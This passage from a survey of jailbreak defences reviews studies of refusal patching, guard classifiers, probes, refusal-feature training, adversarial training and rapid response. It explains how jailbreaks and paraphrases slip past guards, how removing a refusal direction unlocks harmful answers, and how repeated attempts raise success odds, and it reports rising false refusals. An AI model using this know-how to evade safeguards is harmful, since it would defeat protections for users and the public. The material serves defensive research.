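| No patch | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

By the usual formula, the mildest patch was about 68% effective and the next one 100%. The 74% seems to come from all 100 requests, not the 50 in the test, so the comparison is slightly uneven. The result for the mildest patch also depends on the judge, which was GPT-4 for the answers in the table. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, that patch cut the rate from 47% to 10%, an effectiveness of 79%. With a simple set of rules as the judge, the rate fell from 73% to 38%, an effectiveness of 48%. The 5% mix worked almost completely under all three judges, though zero successes on 50 requests can't rule out a true rate of nearly 6%.

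This result is partly good news for patching, because the patch spread from some requests to others within one disguise. The patched model refused the 50 test requests in the new wording, though it had never trained on them in any form. Ordinary refusal training had covered such requests only in their plain form, and a few hundred examples extended the refusals to the new wording.

It is unknown whether the patch also protected against other disguises. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had another grammatical rewording that had worked on 25% of requests with the unpatched GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they report no test of it on the patched versions. They also don't report whether the patched model still answered harmless questions in the rewording it had learned to refuse, the case in the third row of the wizard table. The rise in false refusals suggests that the model became more cautious about sensitive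 topics in general, which may be partly why the patch worked.

Another of their results suggests training against one attack can leave a model open to a very different one. Developers had trained a model called R2D2 specifically to resist GCG, the attack that adds a computer-generated string of characters. The grammatical rewording raised the success rate on R2D2 from 23% to 98%, the highest rate among the eight models in the main test.

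Refusal training is not always this narrow. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite two studies in which safety training in English carried over to other languages. They suggest that models represent the same idea similarly across languages, so a refusal learned in one language applies in another, whereas the grammatical change produces a different representation. This is plausible, but they didn't look inside any model to check.

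### When the wording changes and the meaning doesn't

If guards classified text by its meaning, a paraphrase would get the same verdict as the original. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested this on six guards from Meta, IBM and Google. They reworded answers rather than users' requests, so their results concern guards that check outputs. A small language model wrote several paraphrases of each answer, then removed any it judged to have changed the meaning.

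Between 36% and 75% of the answers that a guard had confidently rated unsafe had at least one paraphrase that the same guard rated safe. Fewer than 1% of the answers confidently rated safe had a paraphrase rated unsafe. Rewording alone could therefore get many harmful answers past these guards, even without a search for wording that would work.

The failure rates of 36% to 75% are probably too high. A set counts as a failure if a single paraphrase changes the verdict, so larger sets fail more often. The samples of unsafe answers also look small (36% for one guard would be 5 out of 14). Some of the paraphrases also changed the meaning. In one printed example, an instruction not to let anyone in became an instruction to prevent unauthorised access, which is a more reasonable request. The guard rated the new version much safer, arguably correctly.

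Guards can also give different verdicts on the same request. Many chatbots look up documents and add them to the user's question before the model answers. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports that adding such documents changed the verdicts of input guards in 3% to 24% of cases (10.9% on average), mostly for the worse.

### Holding out a whole kind of attack

Paraphrasing changes an attack only slightly. To test a classifier on a new attack family, researchers can leave one family out of its training and then test it on that family alone. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, with 10,800 jailbreak attempts that used 35 attack methods on five open models. Their probes used a model's hidden states on the prompt to predict whether the jailbreak would succeed.

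For methods in their training data, the probes' predictions were at least 70% accurate on all five models and over 80% accurate on three. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods and left each one out of training in turn. Mean accuracy on the omitted method was typically under 70% and often below 50%, which is worse than chance. Accuracy below 50% means that features associated with success in the familiar attacks were associated with failure in the new one. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different features of the prompt. The exception was a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning, on which the probes did better with unfamiliar methods.

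A guard only has to recognise a jailbreak, not predict whether it will succeed. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues tested recognition directly in *Beyond AUROC* (2026). One of their detectors, MTK, compares a model's hidden states on a new input with those for 800 harmless and 800 harmful examples, so it works much like a memory bank. They set its threshold to flag about 5% of real users' harmless messages.

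At that setting, the detector missed almost all attacks from one family on three of the four models. Each attack combines a fixed template, a harmful request and a string of extra characters at the end. On Llama 3 8B, the detector caught 0.7% of 850 such attacks, each with a different request. When Tehabsim and colleagues removed only the extra characters, it caught 97%.

They then patched the detector by replacing 200 of its harmful examples with examples that take this family's form. None of the replacements appeared in the test.

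| Model | This family, before | This family, after | Other eleven families, before | Other eleven families, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 71% | 61% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 100% | 79% | 73% |
| Vicuna 7B | 1% | 100% | 56% | 49% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 32% | 47% | 10% |

On two models, the patch raised detection of its target attack from almost nothing to 100%. Replacing the 200 examples with additional ordinary harmful requests had no such effect, so the detector needed examples in the right form. But average detection of the other attack families fell on every model, probably because the new examples also changed the scores of harmless messages. The developer then has to raise the threshold to keep false alarms at 5%, and the detector misses some attacks that used to score just above it. On Mistral, the patch failed against its target and greatly reduced detection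 of other attacks. A patch that weakens detection of other attacks is worse than one that covers only what it was shown, though this problem may be limited to detectors that compare inputs with a fixed set of examples.

Researchers can also test a probe on a whole dataset left out of its training. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmless messages, about 105,000 examples in all, and trained probes on four language models. Fomin measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless message. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 when every dataset was represented in the training data, and 0.912 when each dataset was tested by a probe that had not trained on it. The probe therefore ranked the pair wrongly in 8.8% of cases instead of 0.4%. Across the four models, AUC fell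 by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

Fomin's explanation resembles the wizard example. Eleven of the collections were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe could score well by recognising where a message came from. A classifier trained to identify the source from the model's internal features was right 96.6% of the time. Of the 50 features that mattered most in the attack probes, 28% on one model and 44% on another lost most of their value when Fomin removed a particular collection from training. But switching off the unreliable features on Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed the AUC because other features compensated, so Fomin doesn't claim that the unreliable features cause the drop.

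A detector can miss an attack with familiar wording when the setting is new. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen detectors for prompt injection, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless inputs. One detector, PIGuard, had trained on 1,116 complete inputs from the BIPIA benchmark, which hides attacks in emails, tables and code. It caught 95.1% of the BIPIA attacks but only 2.1% of those in another benchmark, AgentDojo, which hides attacks in the output of an agent's tools, such as a calendar entry.

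PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions from a third collection, but only as short prompts on their own. Liu put all 62 into the product names in a simulated shop's database. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks whose text it had trained on and 55.8% of the others. Having trained on the exact words of an attack gave it no advantage once the words appeared somewhere new. (The second figure rests on only nine instructions, but a large benefit would probably still have been visible.)

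Guards can be much less accurate on newly written prompts than on public ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B fell from 91.0% accuracy on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, and the smallest drop among the ten guards was 6.5 points. Young suggests that the guards' training data may have included the public prompts or very similar ones.

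The comparison exaggerates the drop for some guards, because about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that blocked nothing would have scored 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. Qwen3Guard does badly even after allowing for this, since Young's totals imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones.

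But the new prompts were written for the study, in styles that seemed likely to work, rather than reworded from the old ones. Many presented the request as business or research. Some are also hard to call harmful. One printed example asks what protects a company against people who talk their way in. A guard that allows this question hasn't obviously failed, so Young's result is weaker evidence about surface features than the tests that changed one thing at a time.

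### How much wider training data helps

Most of these classifiers had trained on a narrow range of examples, so a supporter of patching can reply that they should be trained on a wider range. The wizard example supports this reply, since the developer there fixes the guard by adding the two missing kinds of message.

Wang and colleagues' results and Fomin's together support this reply. Both built probes on Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, without training on it. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one harmful collection, and the probes detected 15% or 42% of the AdvBench requests, depending on the training collection. Fomin's probe, trained on all the other collections, detected 91%. It also falsely flagged 0.4% of the harmless requests in Dolly, compared with 6% or 14% for the narrower probes. The gain was smaller on HarmBench, another harmful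 collection, where the narrower probes detected 8% or 29% and Fomin's detected 43%. The probes differed in other ways too, and some of Fomin's collections may closely resemble AdvBench, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a rise from 42% to 91%.

Training on varied examples of a single kind of change also helped. Peng and colleagues trained their guard on about a thousand generated variants of each attack, and it kept most of its effect on altered attacks. Pinneri and Louizos trained their six guards to give all paraphrases of an answer a similar score, without any new human labels. Before this training, about half of the answers the guards confidently rated unsafe had a paraphrase that changed the verdict, and afterwards about one in ten did. Accuracy on a separate safety test stayed the same or improved slightly, so the guards hadn't become consistent just by giving every answer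 the same rating.

They then rewrote the answers in styles that the guards had not trained on, including legal jargon and pirate talk. Training reduced the average share of unsafe answers with a changed verdict from about 48% to 23%. It removed roughly five sixths of the failures on familiar kinds of paraphrase and half of those on unfamiliar ones. That cross-protection is useful, but three of the six guards became more likely to rate a safe answer as unsafe when it was in one of the new styles. For IBM's larger guard, the share of safe answers affected rose from 19% to 27%.

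More training data may do little if it comes from the wrong setting. The best detector in Liu's comparison of agent benchmarks came from Horizon-Labs. Liu found no overlap between its training data and any of the benchmarks, but the detector had trained on inputs like those agents receive. It caught 82% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in the simulated shop, with almost no false alarms. So a detector can recognise attacks it has never trained on, provided they appear in a familiar kind of input.

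So far, specialized training methods have not been a substitute for more varied data. Fomin tried seven standard techniques for making a classifier rely less on which dataset its examples came from, such as giving some examples more weight than others. The best improved accuracy on unfamiliar datasets by 0.7 points, and the worst reduced it by 1.75. One difficulty is that some of the features that identify a dataset also help identify attacks, so removing them makes attacks harder to detect.

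A developer who wants broader data still has to guess which differences will matter. Horizon-Labs guessed well for agents, but its detector caught only 38% of attacks in BIPIA's emails, tables and code.

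## The case for training on what attacks have in common

Horizon-Labs' detector did well in settings that resembled its training data but missed most of the attacks in BIPIA. Some researchers want to avoid guessing which examples a defence will need, so they look for something that every jailbreak has in common and train against that. They hope the model will then also resist attacks nobody has written yet, just as designers of influenza vaccines that target the stalk of haemagglutinin hope to protect against strains that have not yet appeared.

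The common element could be a change that every successful jailbreak causes in the model's hidden states. Such a change is easy to measure, but some attacks may work without it. The common element could also be the harmful request hidden in the message, which every jailbreak contains by definition, although the model still has to find it.

### Removing the refusal feature

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a model's decision to refuse depends largely on a single direction in its hidden states. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, base a defence called ReFAT on this direction, the refusal feature. (Their first author is not the Yu of Test-Time Immunization.) They calculate it separately for each layer:

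r = average h for harmful requests − average h for harmless requests

Here h is the hidden state at the last token of the user's message. The averages came from 500 harmful requests in AdvBench and 500 ordinary instructions. To remove the feature from a new request, they change its hidden state as follows:

h′ = h − r̂(r̂ · h) + m

Here r̂ is r scaled to a length of 1, so r̂ · h measures how far h extends in the refusal direction. The term m is the average of r̂(r̂ · h) over harmless requests. Suppose harmful requests score about 6 on this measure and harmless ones about 1. The operation sets every request's score to 1. A request for bomb-making instructions then has the same score as a request for a cake recipe, but the rest of its hidden state doesn't change.

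With the feature removed, Gemma 7B answered 93% of the harmful test requests, up from 29%, and Llama 3 8B answered 53%, up from 10%. Removing the feature directly requires access to the model's weights, but jailbreaks written as text seem to have a similar effect. Yu, Do and colleagues studied GCG, PAIR, a set of handwritten templates, and AutoDAN, which creates prompts by mixing and mutating earlier ones. For attacks that had worked, they compared the model's hidden states for each harmful request with and without the jailbreak. In all three models they tested, the jailbreak moved the hidden state away from the refusal direction far more than chance would predict.

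They then repeated the successful attacks while holding the feature at its usual value for undisguised harmful requests, and the attacks largely stopped working. This result is less conclusive than it seems, because strengthening a model's tendency to refuse could stop an attack that works in some other way, much as paracetamol lowers a fever whatever caused it. But the models hadn't started refusing everything, because their scores on general tests hardly changed.

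### Training a model to refuse without the feature

ReFAT fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests even when the feature is missing. In a simplified form, the training minimises this quantity:

loss = −p · log P(refusal | h₀) − (1 − p) · log P(refusal | h) − log P(helpful answer | h)

The first two terms average over harmful requests and the third over harmless ones. P is the probability that the model gives the stated reply, and h₀ is the hidden state with the feature removed. Training leaves out m for speed. Yu, Do and colleagues set p to 0.5, so the feature is missing for about half of the harmful requests. The model can make the first term small only by basing its refusals on other signs of harm. Because training changes the hidden states, the training code recalculates the feature every four steps. After training, the model runs with nothing removed.

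The training set had 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless conversations and 150 harmless but alarming questions from XSTest. The success rates below are averages over Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. Ordinary refusal training used the same data but did not remove the feature.

| Attack | No extra training | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 51% | 47% | 14% |
| PAIR | 46% | 34% | 14% |
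| AutoDAN | 31% | 21% | 12% |
| Handwritten templates | 35% | 11% | 7% |
| Refusal feature removed | 77% | 55% | 17% |

ReFAT was 61% to 79% effective against the four text attacks, although it used no examples of them in training. The templates gave an attacker almost no advantage, since the trained models also answered about 6% of the same requests when they were asked in plain words. Ordinary training worked nearly as well as ReFAT against the templates but hardly helped against GCG.

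False refusals changed little on two of the models, but on Mistral they rose from 7.6% to 11.6% of XSTest's harmless questions. ReFAT also takes far less compute than R2D2, the defence that runs GCG throughout training. Yu, Do and colleagues calculated that it needed about 1,700 times fewer passes through the model.

Some GCG attacks still worked. In the printed examples, the added text led the model to reply in Italian or in slang, whereas the refusal feature came from instructions in ordinary English. Yu, Do and colleagues suggest calculating the feature from more varied instructions. That would probably help, but the developer would again have to guess which languages and styles to include.

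### How much do jailbreaks share?

ReFAT's evidence for a common mechanism comes from four attacks. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, started with 26 types of jailbreak and studied the ones that worked well on each model. For each type, they computed a "jailbreak vector", the average difference between a model's hidden states on disguised and plain versions of the same requests. They then subtracted this vector from the model's hidden states while it processed jailbreaks of many types that had worked before.

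On four models with fairly weak safeguards, between 0% and 14% of these jailbreaks still worked after a jailbreak vector was subtracted, depending on the model and the vector. After subtracting a random vector of the same size, 57% to 71% still worked. The vector from GCG, an attack that adds gibberish strings, stopped every test jailbreak, including role-play written in fluent English, on the three models where the researchers tried it.

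A general push towards refusal could explain part of this too. But the vectors also resembled one another, with average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66. They were much less similar to a vector for happiness and to one from translating requests into Italian, which didn't work as a jailbreak. Successful jailbreaks therefore seem to move the hidden states in partly the same direction.

Much of that shared movement weakens the model's signal that a request is harmful. When Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness direction from the vectors before subtracting them, the share of jailbreaks that still worked rose from 2% to 48% on Vicuna 13B and from 0% to 58% on Llama 2 13B. On MPT 7B it rose only from 5% to 7%, so jailbreaks of that model must share something else. The jailbreaks that reduced the harmfulness signal most were also not the most successful.

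Ball and colleagues also propose subtracting the vectors as a possible defence. This worked best on Qwen 14B, but it lowered that model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by up to 16 percentage points. The researchers expect that adjusting the strength and layer of the subtraction would reduce the damage.

The study left out encoded requests and conversations over several turns, and there is reason to think that at least the encoded ones are different. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, applied 33 types of attack to 313 harmful requests and sent the results to 20 models. They wanted to know when a jailbreak that works on one model also works on another. They measured how similar two models are with 10,000 harmless prompts, finding the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt in each model's hidden states:

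similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models ÷ neighbour pairs found in either model

When two models were very similar, strong jailbreaks of one nearly always worked on the other. The researchers then trained some models to imitate others' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. This made the imitator more similar to the original, in one case raising the similarity from 0.28 to 0.42, and jailbreaks that worked on the imitator succeeded more often against the original. The weakness therefore seems to come partly from how models represent text in general, not only from gaps in each model's safety training.

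This is evidence about what models share, not what attacks share. But the later version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), found that persona attacks transferred between models far more often than ciphers. It suggests that attacks in natural language exploit representations that models have in common, while ciphers depend on the quirks of a particular model. If so, a defence based on a common feature may work much better against persona attacks than against ciphers. Kirch and colleagues found that probes often fail on unfamiliar attack types, which also suggests that jailbreaks differ in important ways.

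Angell and colleagues think safeguards in a model's weights will stay vulnerable however much developers strengthen them, and they recommend separate classifiers instead. But the models they tested had ordinary safety training, so it is unclear how well this applies to a model trained with ReFAT to refuse without its main refusal feature.

### Training without any attacks

A developer could also skip real jailbreaks and generate the hidden states that jailbreaks might produce. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) describes a system that does this in two repeating steps. The inner step takes the hidden states of harmful requests that the model refuses and searches for directions that would move them into a jailbroken state, which produces a varied set of simulated states. The outer step trains a mechanism that adjusts hidden states while the model runs. The mechanism learns to push the simulated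 states back towards refusal and leave the hidden states of harmless requests alone. The inner step then searches for states that the improved mechanism doesn't yet handle.

Training on simulated states is more like the body's supply of lymphocytes before any infection than like immune memory. The simulated states are useful if some of them happen to match the states that real jailbreaks cause, just as a few of the lymphocytes' random receptors fit a new pathogen.

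In tests on three models and six families of jailbreak, attack success rates were mostly below 5%. The paper also reports that the simulated states covered more of the space occupied by real jailbreaks as training went on, which would help explain why the defence improved. Because the system never trains on jailbreak prompts, it can't memorise their wording. But the six families were well known, so the results don't show whether the simulated states also cover attacks that work in a new way.

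### Working out what the user wants

*ARMOR* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) takes the other approach and trains a model to find the hidden request. Before it answers, the model writes out three steps of reasoning that the user doesn't see. It first compares the message with a written library of jailbreak strategies to identify which strategy, if any, the message uses. It then writes out what the user is really asking for, and finally checks that request against a safety policy. If someone asks for a scene in which a chemist teaches an apprentice to make a poison, the model should identify the fictional framing, restate the request as one for instructions to make a poison, and refuse.

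The researchers built much of the training data by having a language model disguise known harmful requests, so they knew the right strategy and intent for each example. They put the strategy library in the instructions of the model being trained and randomly left out entries that didn't apply, so that it would learn to use whatever library it is given instead of memorising one.

To test the model on unfamiliar strategies, Zhao and colleagues removed three strategies from the training data, along with about a fifth of the strategy-based examples. They trained a new model and tested it on jailbreaks that used the missing strategies. They then added written descriptions of those strategies to the library, without retraining the model. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered.

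| Strategy | Original Qwen2.5 7B | Trained on the strategy | Strategy left out | Left out, then added to the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded language | 38% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Role-based pressure | 29% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Unusual formats | 44% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

Training was about 90% effective even against the strategies it left out, which is strong cross-protection. Adding the descriptions closed most of the remaining gap, and writing a description is much quicker than a round of training. But the gap was already small. If each test used about 100 prompts, as seems likely from the whole-number percentages, the descriptions stopped only one to four more attacks per strategy.

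A second test used four published attacks that were missing from the library. With no library, the model answered 2% to 20% of the requests, depending on the attack. With the standard library, it answered at most 1%. For example, the success rate of CodeAttack, which disguises requests as programming tasks, fell from 20% to zero. Adding descriptions of the four attacks to the library brought every rate to zero, an improvement of at most one percentage point.

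Zhao and colleagues give two reasons why the model can handle unfamiliar strategies. The library only helps the model find the intent, so the model can often find it without a matching entry. They also think the model has learned that jailbreaks in general hide a harmful purpose. Their results fit this explanation, but the three missing strategies may have had much in common with those left in the training data. Format tricks and coded language both obscure a request, and the library contained other strategies that do the same.

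The model also did well against two automated attackers that kept revising their prompts in response to its answers. One succeeded on 2 of 50 requests (4%) and the other on 4 of 50 (8%), compared with 44% and 66% against OpenAI's o1. This is better evidence than results on a fixed list of attacks, although the sample is small.

The main drawback was false refusals. The model failed to answer 14% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 3% for the original Qwen. The intent behind some requests is also unclear. Someone who asks which household chemicals are dangerous to dogs could be planning to poison one, but it is more likely that their dog has just eaten something.

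### Letting a model invent the attacks

In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) let one language model invent attack strategies and train another to refuse the resulting attacks. They don't specify in advance what attacks have in common, but hope that enough variety will teach the second model something general.

OpenAI's GPT-4o first extracted strategies from ten research papers on jailbreaks. The attacker, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used these strategies to disguise harmful requests and sent them to the defender, which began as a model protected by representation rerouting. When an attack failed, the attacker analysed the failure and proposed a new strategy. The researchers fine-tuned the attacker on its successes during this process. They then trained the defender on the successful attacks, paired with refusals, and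 on ordinary conversations.

To measure progress, they gave the attacker 100 harmful requests that it hadn't trained on and eight attempts at each.

| Attacker | Defender | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Original | 55% |
| After round 1 | Original | 73% |
| After round 1 | After round 1 | 4% |
| After round 2 | After round 1 | 9% |
| After round 2 | After round 2 | 7% |

The first round of defence training was about 95% effective against the attacker that had supplied the examples. The second was 22% effective, but that figure is based on a difference of two requests and could easily be chance.

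The successful strategies also changed. Fiction and role-play made up about a quarter of them at first and under 5% in the second round. Neutral technical language and indirect or hypothetical questions became the largest groups. Pneumococcal disease shifted in a similar way after the first vaccine. One new strategy replaced the harmful request with a list of technical questions, each fairly innocent. Such attacks would be hard for ARMOR too, because no single question reveals the harmful intent.

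Wang, Qin and colleagues call the attacks in the table unseen because the prompts were new. But the same attacker wrote both the training examples and the test prompts, so the defender may have learned that attacker's habits. The team therefore also tried five published attacks from outside the ten papers. Three of these had never worked on the original defender, and a fourth had worked on under 4% of requests. Only the fifth, Simple Adaptive Attack, left much room for improvement. Its success rate fell from 100% to 96% after the first round and to 38% after the second.

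On these figures, the training that stopped almost all of the attacker's own jailbreaks did little against an attack from another source until the second round. The later fall from 100% to 38% is hard to interpret because a language-model judge found that the original defender had resisted most of these attacks, while a rule-based judge counted them as successes. Models with representation rerouting sometimes produce unreadable text, which a judge that checks for standard refusals can wrongly count as compliance. Part of the fall may therefore have occurred only because the defender learned to refuse in ordinary sentences.

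### Attacks of the same period

Yu, Do and colleagues used the same four attacks to find the common mechanism and to test the defence based on it. GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN all date from 2023. Their inventors were trying to break models that relied heavily on the refusal feature, so it isn't surprising that the attacks suppress it. What attacks have in common may therefore depend on the defences they were written to beat. If developers train models to refuse without that feature, attackers will have a reason to look for a different weakness.

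Latent adversarial training (LAT), an older defence, shows how this could happen. It also alters hidden states during training, but it searches for the most damaging change each time instead of removing a fixed feature. In Yu, Do and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, LAT did about as well as ReFAT, with GCG succeeding on 9% of requests, PAIR on 21% and AutoDAN on 0.1%. Wang, Qin and colleagues later tried their attacker's new strategies on a model trained with LAT. The attacker had practised only on the other defence, but it succeeded on 57% of requests after one round of training and 60% after two.

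Some of that increase comes from the eight attempts per request. If the attempts were independent, a 10% chance of success on each would produce a 57% success rate. But PAIR also makes repeated attempts and reached only 21%. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but LAT's good results on older attacks predicted its performance against the new ones poorly.

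Wang, Qin and colleagues propose continuing the contest so that the defender always trains on recent attacks. Zhao and colleagues would add each new strategy to ARMOR's library, and they expect the model to recognise hidden intent in the meantime. *Steering Beyond the Support* avoids using real attacks in training, which at least stops a defence from learning patterns specific to one year's attacks.

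In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) write that adversarial training, in which a model trains against attacks or simulated attacks, often fails on newly developed jailbreaks. But they think new jailbreaks mostly recombine skills used in earlier ones. They built a "jailbreak dictionary" of these skills from known attacks and report that it can accurately reconstruct unseen attacks.

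If Dabas and colleagues are right, attacks from different years have more in common than they seem to. But reconstructing an attack after it appears is easier than stopping it beforehand, because knowing the skills that attacks draw on doesn't reveal how the next one will combine them. Dabas and colleagues therefore also train models on many combinations of skills, which they say generalises well to unseen jailbreaks. This resembles proliferation, but it mixes tactics from different attacks instead of producing more examples of one.

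## Whether patching can keep pace with attackers, and what each patch costs

Attackers that kept revising their prompts still got ARMOR to answer 4% to 8% of harmful requests. A developer that trains on what attacks have in common will probably have fewer jailbreaks to patch, but it will still have some. How well patching works depends on how much harm attackers do before each patch arrives and how the patches affect the model's other users.

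### When learning after the fact is enough

Peng and colleagues, whose guard learned from a single example of each attack family, say such a system would prevent real misuse only if the developer notices a new jailbreak before many people exploit it and ships an update quickly. Any failures in the meantime also have to be fairly minor.

New jailbreaks are easier to notice when most people who find them mean no harm but use much the same methods as those who do, and when people first try them on something trivial, such as getting the model to swear. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company looks for jailbreaks of the guard classifiers it introduced with Claude Opus 4, mainly to stop the model from helping with biological weapons. The company runs slower, more accurate classifiers on conversations afterwards, when a delay no longer bothers the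 user. Contractors watch public forums and black markets. The company also pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks, which work on most dangerous questions in a field. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), rewards range from $1,500 to $26,000. If a skilled person needs about 50 hours to find a good universal jailbreak, the top reward comes to $520 an hour.

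Governments can help too. OpenAI says it improved its monitoring systems using more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from the UK AI Security Institute, which included universal jailbreaks of those systems.

Reporting a jailbreak helps only if the developer acts on the report. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relays a security researcher's complaint that a jailbreak of Anthropic's chatbots still works and that the company doesn't answer emails about such problems. The researcher had described several ways around the chatbots' protections in July. This is one person's account, and a developer might also knowingly leave a working jailbreak open because it doesn't consider it severe. IT Brief New Zealand describes a draft scale from Anthropic for jailbreaks that help with hacking. On this scale, a technique counts as severe only if it gives attackers something they couldn't easily get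 elsewhere, or saves them a good deal of skill, time or money.

Once Anthropic has decided to act, training is the quickest step. Anthropic says that making a new guard from generated copies of an attack takes 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it takes one to two hours. Deploying the guard can take days, so an ordinary patch often takes between one and ten days. An attack that exposes a basic flaw may require a new kind of defence, which takes weeks or months.

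The company expects a highly effective public jailbreak to be available on one day in every five to ten, or less. Whether it can manage that depends on how often new ones appear:

share of days exposed = days each jailbreak stays usable ÷ days between new jailbreaks

If each jailbreak stays usable for five days and no two overlap, Anthropic can tolerate a new one every 25 to 50 days. If one appeared every week, attackers would have a working jailbreak five days out of seven. Faster training would barely change this, because most of the delay comes from noticing the attack and shipping the patch.

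### One answer can be too many

Suppose a jailbreak gets a chatbot to write abusive messages. Each message does some harm, and a patch on the third day prevents the messages people would have sent after that. If the same jailbreak gives someone workable instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands, the patch doesn't help, because that person has already saved the instructions. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may not be enough on its own when a single harmful answer can do great damage.

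Anthropic argues that a person with only basic scientific training would usually need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological or chemical weapon, because the work is difficult and goes wrong at many points. A jailbreak that stops working after a few days would then leave them stuck partway.

A public test of an earlier Anthropic guard gives this some support. Anthropic asked people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the guard on the first question, only four got past it on all eight, and each needed at least an estimated 33 hours. Even after they had answers to the first seven questions, the last took three hours or more. The jailbreaks also tended to make the answers less detailed than those of an unguarded model, although Anthropic points out that people moved on as soon as an answer was good enough to pass.

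Patching is less effective if someone can get most of what they need in one sitting. A person who knows in advance what to ask can fit dozens of questions into an afternoon, so patching interrupts them only if important questions come up during the work. Anthropic acknowledges that somebody might obtain a useful plan quickly and then carry it out without the model, but it left such cases out of its main analysis. It also considers a person who finds a universal jailbreak and tells nobody, in which case there may be no public post or bounty report to start the patching process. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, because the person would have to find the jailbreak well before everyone else who is looking.

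For the most dangerous requests, patching can shorten how long a jailbreak works, but the defence already in place has to stop the first attempt.

### Fifty tries at 1.3%

With Peng and colleagues' best guard, about 1.3% of test attacks still succeeded. This is an average over all six families, in both seen and altered forms. If each attempt has a 1.3% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is:

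1 − 0.987^50 ≈ 0.48

An attacker who fails on 98.7% of attempts has almost an even chance of getting an answer within 50 attempts. With 100 attempts the chance is 73%, and with 200 it is 93%.

Attempts are often not independent, and assuming they are can make an estimate too high or too low. Someone who sends the same blocked message 50 times has effectively made one attempt.

An average can also combine attacks that nearly always fail with attacks that often work. Suppose five of the six families never succeed and the sixth succeeds 7.8% of the time. The average is still 1.3%, but an attacker who uses only the sixth family has a 98% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. Attackers share attacks that work, so the family with the highest success rate matters more than the average.

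Attackers also learn from each refusal, which improves their chances on later attempts, but each failed attempt gives the developer evidence. Fifty blocked questions about nerve agents from one account are easy to notice, and the developer can close the account or patch the guard before the next attempt. The attacker can open more accounts, but that takes time and sometimes money.

The 48% figure is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the risk. A developer has to test the system against a persistent attacker to find out what one can do.

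### Old attacks and adaptive attackers

An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and changes the attack to get around it. Such attackers have beaten many published defences. *Rapid Poison* cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against defences that were reportedly almost completely robust.

Anthropic's published test of rapid response used about 16,000 prompts that people had written while attacking its earlier guards. The company split the prompts into two halves by date, trained a guard on generated variants of the attacks in the first half, and tested it on the second. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, a reduction of about 95%.

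This is a better test than Peng and colleagues' altered versions, because people wrote the later attacks to get past a real guard. But they were targeting the old guard and had never seen the new one refuse anything, so they hadn't adapted their attacks to it. The same people may also have contributed to both halves and reused their favourite tricks. Even at a 0.53% success rate per attempt, 50 independent attempts would have a 23% chance of at least one success.

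*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist prompt injections, for example in emails and calendar entries. Google DeepMind tested both old and adaptive attacks, and counted an attack as a success if it got the model to send the user's private information to the attacker.

The researchers used automated attackers to write thousands of injections that worked. To get an example of good behaviour for each one, they added a warning to the prompt and kept the responses in which the model ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. They then fine-tuned the model on these examples and trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

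The first test used 1,799 prompts with injections written for Gemini 2.0. The injections succeeded 92% of the time on the old model and 18% on the new one, an effectiveness of about 80%. The prompts used five tools that were missing from the new model's training against injections, so the protection carried over to new settings.

Then they used three automated attacks to search for new injections against Gemini 2.5 itself. TAP and Actor Critic produce injections in ordinary language, while Beam Search produces random-looking strings. The table gives the success rate of the best injection each attack found for stealing a passport number. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

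| Attacker | Where the injection was | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 | Effectiveness |
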